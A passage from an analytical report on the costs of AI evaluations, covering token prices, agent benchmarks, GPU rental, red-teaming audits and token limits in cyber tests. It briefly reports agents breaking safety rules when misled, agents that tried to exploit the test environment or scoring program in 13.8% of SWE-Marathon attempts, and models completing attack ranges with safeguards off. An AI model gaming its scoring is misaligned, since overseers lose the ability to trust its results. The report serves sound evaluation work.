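| September 2026, peak | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, each new model in the table cost no more than the one listed before it. Some of the fall in Anthropic's prices may have come before rents began to rise. Prices for older models did not change. Anthropic charged the same for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 in November 2026 as in September 2025, a period that covers the whole rise in rents.

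It is not very surprising that token prices fell while compute rents rose. Large developers rent much of their computing power on multi-year contracts at fixed prices, and better software has greatly increased the number of tokens each chip can process. Competition may also have kept token prices down. Token prices might have fallen further if rents had not risen.

DeepSeek is the exception. Between late May and September, its off-peak prices for V4 Pro rose by 52% for input and 128% for output, and the price of cached input rose sixfold. The cost of the 60-step attempt with caching rose from 5 cents to 13 cents off-peak and 25 cents at peak hours. DeepSeek charged double during the Beijing working day, which suggests that it was short of chips at those times. But the May price may simply have been too low to last, and chip supply in China may not have followed the rental indexes. DeepSeek's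 next small model, V4.1 Flash, was cheaper again in October, at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output off-peak.

Scarcity may also be affecting the terms of sale. OpenAI is withdrawing "flex", a slower service at half price, and the newer discounts are smaller, at 30% for requests that can wait two hours and 40% for those that can wait eight. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027, but this is weak evidence of rising costs because Google had announced the lower price as introductory.

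The cost of testing Anthropic's most expensive general model fell despite upward pressure on prices from the chip market. With caching, the 60-step attempt cost $5.58 with Opus 4.1 in September 2025. The same text costs about $2.49 with Fable 5.2, after allowing for the 30% more tokens its newer tokenizer produces.

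## How the kind of test changes the bill

The price comparisons above used an agent that takes 60 steps. Many evaluations need much less compute. In a question set, each item takes a single request because the model answers it once. Other tests need more compute because the agent has to train or run AI models itself, which requires GPUs in its sandbox.

The table shows the cost of one attempt at each kind of test with Claude Opus 5.5. The question has 500 tokens and the answer has 1,000, most of them reasoning. The agent test is the 60-step one, with caching. The last row adds the cost of eight hours on one H100 at Lambda's October price of $3.99 an hour.

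| Kind of test | Cost of one attempt | If token prices halve | If GPU rental halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | $0.022 | $0.011 | $0.022 |
| Agent | $1.13 | $0.57 | $1.13 |
| Agent that trains a model | $33.05 | $32.49 | $17.09 |

A hundred attempts therefore cost about $2, $113 and $3,305. An agent would probably take more than 60 steps in eight hours, but even if it used five times as many tokens, GPU rental would still make up 85% of the total cost of the eight-hour attempts.

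On SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, OpenAI's older model o3 showed a similar gap between answering directly and working as an agent. According to *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, a public leaderboard page, o3 solved three problems (4.6%) for $6.03 when it answered without tools. As an agent with tools, it solved six (9.2%) for $111.11, about 18 times the cost.

Question sets used to be expensive because they were large. HELM, a 2022 collection of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in API charges, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. A large set can still be expensive. At 2.2 cents each, 100,000 questions cost $2,200, or $1,100 with a batch discount.

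### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest public accounts of what agent tests cost. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely around that average. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost 150 times as much per input token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average cost per pass also varied by benchmark, from $13 for one set of data-analysis tasks to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

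Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the leaderboard after it had grown. The 242 passes cost about $46,000.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost per pass | Highest cost per pass | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
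| SciCode | Writes scientific programs | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO | Solves competition programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

Testing one agent on all seven costs about $800 at the median. The cheapest pass on the leaderboard, on SciCode, cost 12 cents.

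Higher spending often did not improve results. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 to run and reached 40% accuracy, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, about a ninth as much, and reached 42%.

Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how much the scaffold matters, but the two agents also used different models. With o3, which ran in both scaffolds, Browser-Use cost only 44% more than SeeAct. Sonnet 4's input price was 2.4 times GPT-5's. If the scaffold made the same difference with the other models, scaffold and price together would explain a cost ratio of about 3.4. The rest presumably came from Sonnet 4 using more tokens.

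The $2,829 pass is harder to explain. In that run, o3 scored 28% on GAIA using HAL's general-purpose scaffold. In a scaffold made for research questions, the same model scored 33% for $136. The general-purpose scaffold was not expensive with other models. *GAIA Benchmark*, an earlier page of the leaderboard, lists DeepSeek V3 in the same scaffold scoring 36% for $4.97. With o4-mini at high reasoning effort, the general-purpose scaffold cost about a third as much as the research scaffold.

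Some of these dollar figures are wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs of 333 HAL passes from the token logs. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, so most figures are about right, but a few were far too high. The leaderboard had apparently counted cached tokens twice in two passes, listing one at $1,790 instead of about $180. It had also priced 16 o3 passes at the model's original rate, five times the later one. It is unclear whether the $2,829 pass is among them. If so, it would cost about $566 at the later rate, which would still make it the most expensive o3 pass on GAIA by a wide margin.

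The medians in the table are therefore a better guide to a budget than the maximums. But they are for models from 2025, and running the same tasks today would use a different number of tokens at different prices.

Kapoor and colleagues also paid to test one scaffold on the airline benchmark, then had to discard the results because they found that the scaffold's instructions included examples from the benchmark.

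### How much depends on the scaffold

Several studies report a much larger scaffold effect than the 44% for o3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The article attributes this difference to the choice of scaffold. But a configuration usually includes a model as well as a scaffold, and the article does not break the figure down by model. Token prices vary so much between models that the choice of model could account for a large part of the difference.

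In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. With the model held fixed, the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Pass rates differed by at most eight points.

Goose's reported token use looks too low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it used 28,142 tokens per solved task, solved about half the tasks and averaged 18 turns, which works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. An agent that resends its history at every step would normally use more than that on instructions and tool descriptions alone. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of log and list token accounting among the likely reasons for the gap. The other two scaffolds reported tokens in the same way, and their token use differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

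Two later studies also found smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and compared costs for the five they accessed through an API. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of 642 coding tasks, reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds tried.

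For a given model, it therefore seems reasonable to allow for the choice of scaffold changing the cost by a factor of up to about four. Which scaffold is cheaper depends on the model, so a tester cannot simply look it up.

Liu and Han attribute the differences to the text a scaffold sends with every step, how much of the record it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Caching reduces the cost of the text sent with every step. If a scaffold adds 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to each request in the 60-step attempt, the cost with Opus 5.5 rises by $4.80 without caching and by about $0.34 with caching. The smaller increase is still 30% of the original $1.13.

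Paying for a more elaborate scaffold does not reliably raise the score. In Liu and Han's tests, no scaffold led consistently, and switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* similarly found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

Some pairs of model and scaffold were exceptions. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode solved 14 percentage points more of the hard tasks than a simpler scaffold, but with Qwen3.8-27B it trailed both alternatives by 8 to 9 points on a larger set. These differences matter to safety testers, who usually want to know the most a model can do. Trying three scaffolds to find the best one costs roughly three times as much as using one.

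### What agent tests cost in 2026

Recent benchmarks show how much the cost of an attempt depends on the length of the task. The table includes some benchmarks from earlier sections. Each range runs from the cheapest model listed to the most expensive.

| Benchmark | Task | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | Construction finance | $0.004–0.29 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Business records and customer service | $0.009–0.34 |
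| STAGE-Claw | Personal assistance | $0.17–6.55 |
| BABA-Bench | Getting a patient medical care | $0.20–5.46 |
| FutureSim, models bought by the token | Predicting events from three months of news | $50–150 |

*CFAgentBench* (2026) is cheap to run because its tasks are short. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or about 51,000 tokens per attempt. The 200 attempts cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models. The highest figure, $57 for Claude Opus 4.8, is an estimate that applies Claude's prices to DeepSeek-V3.1's token counts. A model that reasons at greater length would cost more.

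*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found little relation between cost and accuracy among the leading models. Claude Opus 5 completed 459 of 555 tasks for $191, while GPT-5.6 Luna completed 448 for $4.77. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the most, 464, for $16.12 at an introductory price.

Someone ranking office assistants could reasonably leave out the expensive models, but a safety tester usually needs to assess a particular new model, and the newest models tend to be the most expensive.

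Harder tasks also cost more. On the software tasks in HAL, Srinivasan and Menzies found that attempts at the hardest tasks, which fewer than 30% of agents solved, cost an average of $4.38, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, because agents that were failing kept going.

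Tests of dangerous abilities often include tasks that current models cannot yet do, so a budget based on easy tasks is likely to be too small. The token limit caps the cost of a failed attempt.

### Tests that need their own GPUs

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven tasks in AI research engineering. The agent gets eight hours and between one and six H100s for each task. One pass through all seven therefore takes between 56 GPU-hours, if every task used one H100, and 336, if every task used six.

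This costs $140 to $840 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes. It would cost $223 to $1,341 at Lambda's October price and $619 to $3,716 at Google's on-demand price. A tester whose seller rents H100s only in groups of eight would pay for 448 GPU-hours, no matter how many the tasks use.

In PaperBench (2025), an agent reproduces published research papers. A full pass covers 20 papers and costs about $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for grading with a cheap judge. With the more expensive judge, grading would cost $16,600, about twice as much as the attempts. Grading is so expensive because the judge has to check 8,316 separate criteria, about 416 per paper.

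Each PaperBench attempt also uses a small GPU, an Nvidia A10, for 12 hours. At $1.50 an hour, this adds only $360 to a pass. Tokens can therefore make up most of the cost even when a test needs GPUs, as the next table shows. Its figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* and *ResearchGym*. The first two benchmarks are from 2024, and the token costs for the first three are for models that are now old.

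| Benchmark | GPU-hours per pass | GPU cost | Token cost | GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | 56–336, H100 | $140–840 | about $860 | 14–49% |
| MLE-bench (2024) | 1,800, A10 | $2,700 | about $2,800 | 49% |
| PaperBench (2025) | 240, A10 | $360 | $9,320, with grading | 4% |
| ResearchGym (2026) | 360, one small GPU per task | $360 | just over $300 | about 54% |

The token cost for RE-Bench is inferred from the budgets listed in *ResearchGym*, which are $466 for PaperBench and $123 for RE-Bench. The PaperBench budget equals the cost of one attempt and its grading, so the RE-Bench budget is probably also for one attempt. Seven attempts would then cost about $860.

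When token prices fall, GPUs' share of the bill rises. If token prices halved, a pass of PaperBench would cost 48% less, but one of ResearchGym only about 23% less.

Renting a faster chip can lower the bill for a tester who hosts a model, but not for one who runs RE-Bench. RE-Bench has a fixed time limit, so a more expensive chip raises the bill and also makes the task easier.

The tester pays for the sandbox's GPUs even when they are idle. If the model spends two of the eight hours reading and writing while six H100s sit idle, that costs $48 at Lambda's price. A shorter time limit would save more. In ResearchGym, an agent based on GPT-5 stopped improving after about nine hours, although some tasks allowed 24.

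*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of robot control, reports more than 28,000 H100 hours and over $120,000 in API charges for some 55,000 task attempts. Part of the GPU total is an estimate. The GPU time would cost about $112,000 at Lambda's October price, nearly as much as the API charges, and about $66,000 at the one-year contract price from March. These totals cover a whole research project, including the search for better scaffolds, so they are a poor guide to the price of a single pass. Still, when a test itself needs GPUs, contract terms can change the bill for a large evaluation by tens of thousands of dollars.

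### Attackers, simulated users and judges

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves instead of what it can do. In automated red-teaming, one model tries to make another misbehave. In a multi-turn behavioural audit, one model plays the user or an attacker through a long conversation, and a judge model then reads the transcript and decides whether the tested model did anything wrong. The tester pays for the tokens all these models use.

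*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, shopping and travel that included attempts to mislead the agent. One model played the user, and a second copy of the same model judged the results. The agents broke the safety rules in 25% to 60% of cases, averaged over all tasks.

The test required 5,250 attempts, each with its own simulated user and judge. Zheng and colleagues also repeated all the food-delivery attempts with a different model simulating the user, to check that the results did not depend on the choice of model. This added 1,750 attempts, a third more.

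Two human annotators then reviewed each of the judge's verdicts, a total of 10,500 reviews, and changed fewer than 5% of the verdicts. If each review took three minutes and annotators cost $15 an hour, the checking would cost about $7,900. Since so few verdicts changed, a later tester could probably review only a sample.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, the agents' attempts made up most of the bill, and judging was only a small part. The bill is split differently when the test is a conversation with an attacker, because the attacker, like the model under test, has to reread the conversation at every turn.

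In a hypothetical audit with 20 turns, the attacker writes 300 tokens per turn and the model under test replies with 500. The attacker's instructions are 3,000 tokens long. At the end, the judge reads the conversation and 2,000 tokens of criteria, then writes 1,000 tokens. All three roles use Opus 5.5.

| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
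| Model under test | 158,000 | 10,000 | $0.83 | $0.31 |
| Attacker | 212,000 | 6,000 | $0.97 | $0.25 |
| Judge | 18,000 | 1,000 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Total | 388,000 | 17,000 | $1.89 | $0.65 |

In both cases, the tokens used by the model under test account for less than half of the bill. Published costs can understate the total by leaving out other expenses. The figures in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, for example, exclude the simulated user and the judge.

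Caching doesn't lower the judge's cost, because the judge reads each conversation only once, so its share of the bill rises from 5% to 14%. The same happens in ordinary agent tests. Opus 5.5 would cost $0.26 to read the 60,000-token record of the 60-step attempt and write a short verdict, adding 23% to the $1.13 cost of the attempt. The verdict isn't needed immediately, so a batch discount would halve the judging cost.

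GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much per token, so using it as the attacker and judge would cut the cost of the audit from $0.65 to $0.48. But if it is a less skilled attacker, the model under test would look safer than it is.

Red-teaming also becomes more expensive as models become safer. If the attacker succeeds in 25% of conversations, as in the best average result in *Risky-Bench*, each failure found costs $2.60 on average. At a 1% success rate, the average rises to $65.

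## How the token limit changes the cost and the result

A token limit is the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt. It prevents failing attempts from using up the budget, but it also ends some attempts that would have succeeded later, so the score understates what the model can do.

A token limit allows fewer steps than its size suggests, because text normally counts toward the limit again each time the agent rereads it. The agent in the earlier example reaches 2.5 million tokens after about 70 steps and 20 million after about 200. By then its record is 200,000 tokens long, the most that some recent models can hold at once. To go further, the scaffold has to replace older parts of the record with a summary, a method called compaction. If it does this whenever the record reaches 130,000 tokens, and the summaries are very short, a limit of 50 million tokens allows about 770 steps. With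 Claude Opus 5.5 and caching, that attempt would cost about $20, or $0.40 per million tokens.

### Tests with much larger limits

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how scores change when the token limit rises. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. The main tests all used the same simple scaffold, with compaction at 130,000 tokens.

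Each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether the agent's answer was right, and the agent could try again if it was wrong. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The five main benchmarks required 23,880 attempts. The cyber tests also had five attempts per task, but only with feedback.

The table shows the average gain when the token limit rises from the usual one in published tests to the one in the study. Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is counted from the top of the range.

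| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
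| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given |
| The Last Ones (simulated company network) | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given |

The gain on FrontierMath was about 1.4 of the 12 tasks, and it varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a tester who raised the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens would pay for up to 14 million more tokens per attempt and see almost no change in the results.

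The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the token limit they are measured from. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers the same tests, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Most of the benefit therefore came within the range testers already use, and a tester at the low end of that range would miss it.

Under the generous scoring rules, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and got credit if any was right, without having to identify which. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Some of the gain from a larger token limit therefore comes from more guesses, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Whether feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run code to see if it works,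 but someone asking an expert question usually has no answer key.

Newer models reached higher scores at high token limits, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early as the limit rose, while later ones mostly kept improving. A low limit can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

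If every attempt on the five main benchmarks had reached its limit, the study would have used about 330 billion tokens, which would have cost about $130,000 at $0.40 per million. Actual use was lower because most attempts ended when the agent got the answer right or began to repeat itself.

### What late successes cost in cyber tests

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and using security weaknesses. In March 2026 AISI published results from a subset of these tasks, alongside similar tests by Irregular, an AI security company. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

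An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 steps, and its average cost was under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most others, and close to $100 for a few. A test needs many attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

In AISI's results, each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

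Success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token limit)

Here b is the gain from one doubling. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. This is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. Doubling the limit from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds at most 2 million tokens to an attempt, while doubling it from 50 million to 100 million adds up to 50 million for the same 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, a 50% success rate would require a limit of about 660 million tokens, but the pattern can't continue indefinitely because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

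### Longer tasks need more tokens

A single limit for all tasks affects the longest ones most. AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and the relationship was roughly a power law:

Tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

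AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is hard to reconcile with the fitted exponents, which imply that a task 60 times as long should take 18 to 60 times as many tokens, not 1,000 times as many. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If the power law holds from there, a 40-hour task would need about 50 to 60 million tokens.

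The limit also affects the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model can do with a given chance of success. AISI uses an 80% chance. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the leading models on its narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

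Progress between models also looked faster at the higher limit, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. That increase would shorten a time horizon's doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them.

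The 2-hour figure also looks low for the best models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. That is at most about 0.3 million tokens per hour of human work, compared with 1.5 million on The Last Ones. The 2 hours may describe a trend line through several models, and the number of tokens a long task requires may be falling quickly.

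AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5 million token limit for tracking progress over time. It says the limit understates what models can do but makes them comparable. It also says that without a limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

### Attempts that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks from start to finish. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on it and expected them to do even better with more. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

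In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range called Zero Energy. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, both models solved it in every completed attempt, with their cyber safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
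|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the averages were close to the medians, the 23 successful attempts cost about $6,700 in total. The range took five months to design, build and secure, which probably cost much more than those attempts.

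The median cost fell by 61% between the two models. The list price of the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 20% lower, which alone would have reduced the median from $429 to $343. If both costs reflect list prices, the rest of the fall came from using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of tokens, and this saved more than the lower price did.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, $168 would buy very roughly 200 million tokens for an agent that works like the one in the earlier example. If so, the 100-million-token limit that AISI used for The Last Ones might have stopped a typical successful attempt halfway.

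Long software projects can cost even more. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, and its version must give exactly the same output on a large set of tests.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so even they did not solve the task under the benchmark's strict rule.

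Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per attempt. A $10 limit would have stopped the $251 attempt after 4% of its spending. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, at the launch in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Models may have seen some of the original programs in training, which could inflate these results.

For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks and limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The 90 attempts would cost about $22,600 at $251 each, or $234,000 at $2,600 each. The time limit may matter more than the token limit for some models, since it would have stopped the 19-day attempt just over a third of the way through.

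A few very long attempts can use up much of a budget. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large software tasks. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million, more than running all 20 tasks once at the average length. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test environment or the scoring program, so testers also have to budget for checking long records for cheating.

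### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a measure of whether a cyber task is economically feasible for an AI agent. This cost depends strongly on the token limit. Each success is expensive at a very low limit because almost no attempts succeed, and at a very high limit the tester spends most of the money on attempts that will never succeed.

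If F(t) is the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens, and attempts stop when they succeed, then with a limit of L tokens

Average tokens per attempt = ∫₀ᴸ (1 − F(t)) dt

Cost per success = price per token × average tokens per attempt / F(L)

The integral adds up the tokens used by attempts that are still running. The next table applies the formula to 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks. The number of successes is invented, and tokens cost $0.40 per million. On average, attempts that succeed between two consecutive limits stop halfway between them.

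| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 million | 5 | $79 | $16 | $10 |
| 5 million | 16 | $186 | $12 | $10 |
| 10 million | 24 | $346 | $14 | $20 |
| 20 million | 29 | $640 | $22 | $59 |
| 50 million | 32 | $1,474 | $46 | $278 |
| 100 million | 33 | $2,824 | $86 | $1,350 |

As the token limit increases, the cost per success falls while each additional success costs less than the average so far, and rises once each costs more. Among the limits compared here, the cost per success is lowest at 5 million tokens, where it is $12. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult tasks.

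AISI suggests that testers look for the token limit with the lowest cost per success, to measure ability without overspending. This seems doubtful when the purpose is to find the most a model can do. In the example, a tester who chose 5 million tokens would report a success rate of 16%, less than half the 33% the model reaches with a higher limit. The lowest cost per success is more useful for estimating what an attacker would pay, because an attacker can give up on an attempt and start another.

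### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can use them on one attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their records. With ten attempts, they counted a task as solved if at least one succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten attempts become better |
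|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

(For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted any score above the median as a success.)

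Splitting the budget across ten attempts helped most on the benchmarks without tools, where an answer takes few tokens. On the benchmarks with tools, it helped only when the budget was large enough for each attempt to make real progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

Several shorter attempts may beat one very long attempt that uses the same number of tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but eventually fell behind.

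Attempts that use the same total number of tokens can differ in cost. In the earlier example, one attempt of 10 million tokens covers about 140 steps, while ten attempts of 1 million tokens cover about 440 steps in total, because each short attempt has a shorter record to reread. The ten attempts therefore produce more output and contain more new text, and with Opus 5.5 they would cost about $7.60, compared with $3.80 for the single attempt. Splitting the budget would look less attractive if the comparison used dollars instead of tokens.

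### Choosing a high enough limit

An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens also shows what would have happened at 10 million, as long as the agent does not adjust its work to the limit. Testers can read the score at every lower limit from the same records, so they mostly don't need separate tests at low limits. AISI now reports results at several limits and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether additional tokens still let agents complete harder tasks.

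McFadyen and colleagues used a simple test of whether a score had levelled off:

Growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A model's score counts as levelled off here if the estimated gain from ten times as many tokens is below 1 point. By this test, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the narrow cyber tasks and three of five on The Last Ones.

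The threshold is very strict for a small benchmark. A growth of 1 point corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points between half the limit and the full limit. FrontierMath had 60 attempts per model in each condition, so one success is worth 1.7 points, and a single late success makes the score count as still rising. A tester with few tasks needs more attempts to distinguish a slowly rising score from a flat one.

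A flat curve can also have different causes. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off, but Sonnet 4.5 was apparently stuck near the beginning of the task and Mythos Preview was near the end. A limit on steps or time can also flatten the curve before the agent has used all its tokens.

Without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench attempts ran out of tokens, compared with 8% on SWE-Bench Pro, 6% on FrontierMath and none on HealthBench. Almost all the others ended because the agent gave the same answer three times in a row. Raising the limit can help only attempts that reach it, so a tester should first check how many do. With a better scaffold, some of the agents that repeated themselves might have tried something new, and they would then have needed more tokens.

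A token limit that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores with token use across several half-year periods. Additional tokens brought smaller and smaller gains in every period, but the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next. Most of the comparison is between different models, so it cannot show exactly where any one model stops improving.

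Separate token limits probably make more sense than a single limit when a test's tasks vary widely in length. The Last Ones implies a rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a one-hour task would get a few million tokens and a 20-hour task at least 30 million, with a generous margin for less efficient agents.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap attempts

If testers could predict the score at 50 million tokens from attempts limited to 5 million, they would save most of the cost. AISI is developing methods for this but lists it as an open question.

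Extending the logarithmic trend to predict results at a higher token limit can produce large errors. In the cost-per-success example, the number of successes rises from 5 at 2 million tokens to 16 at 5 million, or 8.3 per doubling. Extending that line to 50 million predicts 44 successes, but the example has 32. The trend can also predict too few successes when a task requires a minimum number of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so attempts that stopped at 10 million would all have failed, with no sign that a higher limit would lead to success. Partial credit makes prediction easier in such cases. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps, so even a short attempt shows how far the agent got and how quickly.

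Results from older models are a poor substitute for running expensive attempts with a new one. Newer models tend to gain more from additional tokens, although AISI finds that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was zero, so nobody could have predicted the Zero Energy results by extrapolating from it.

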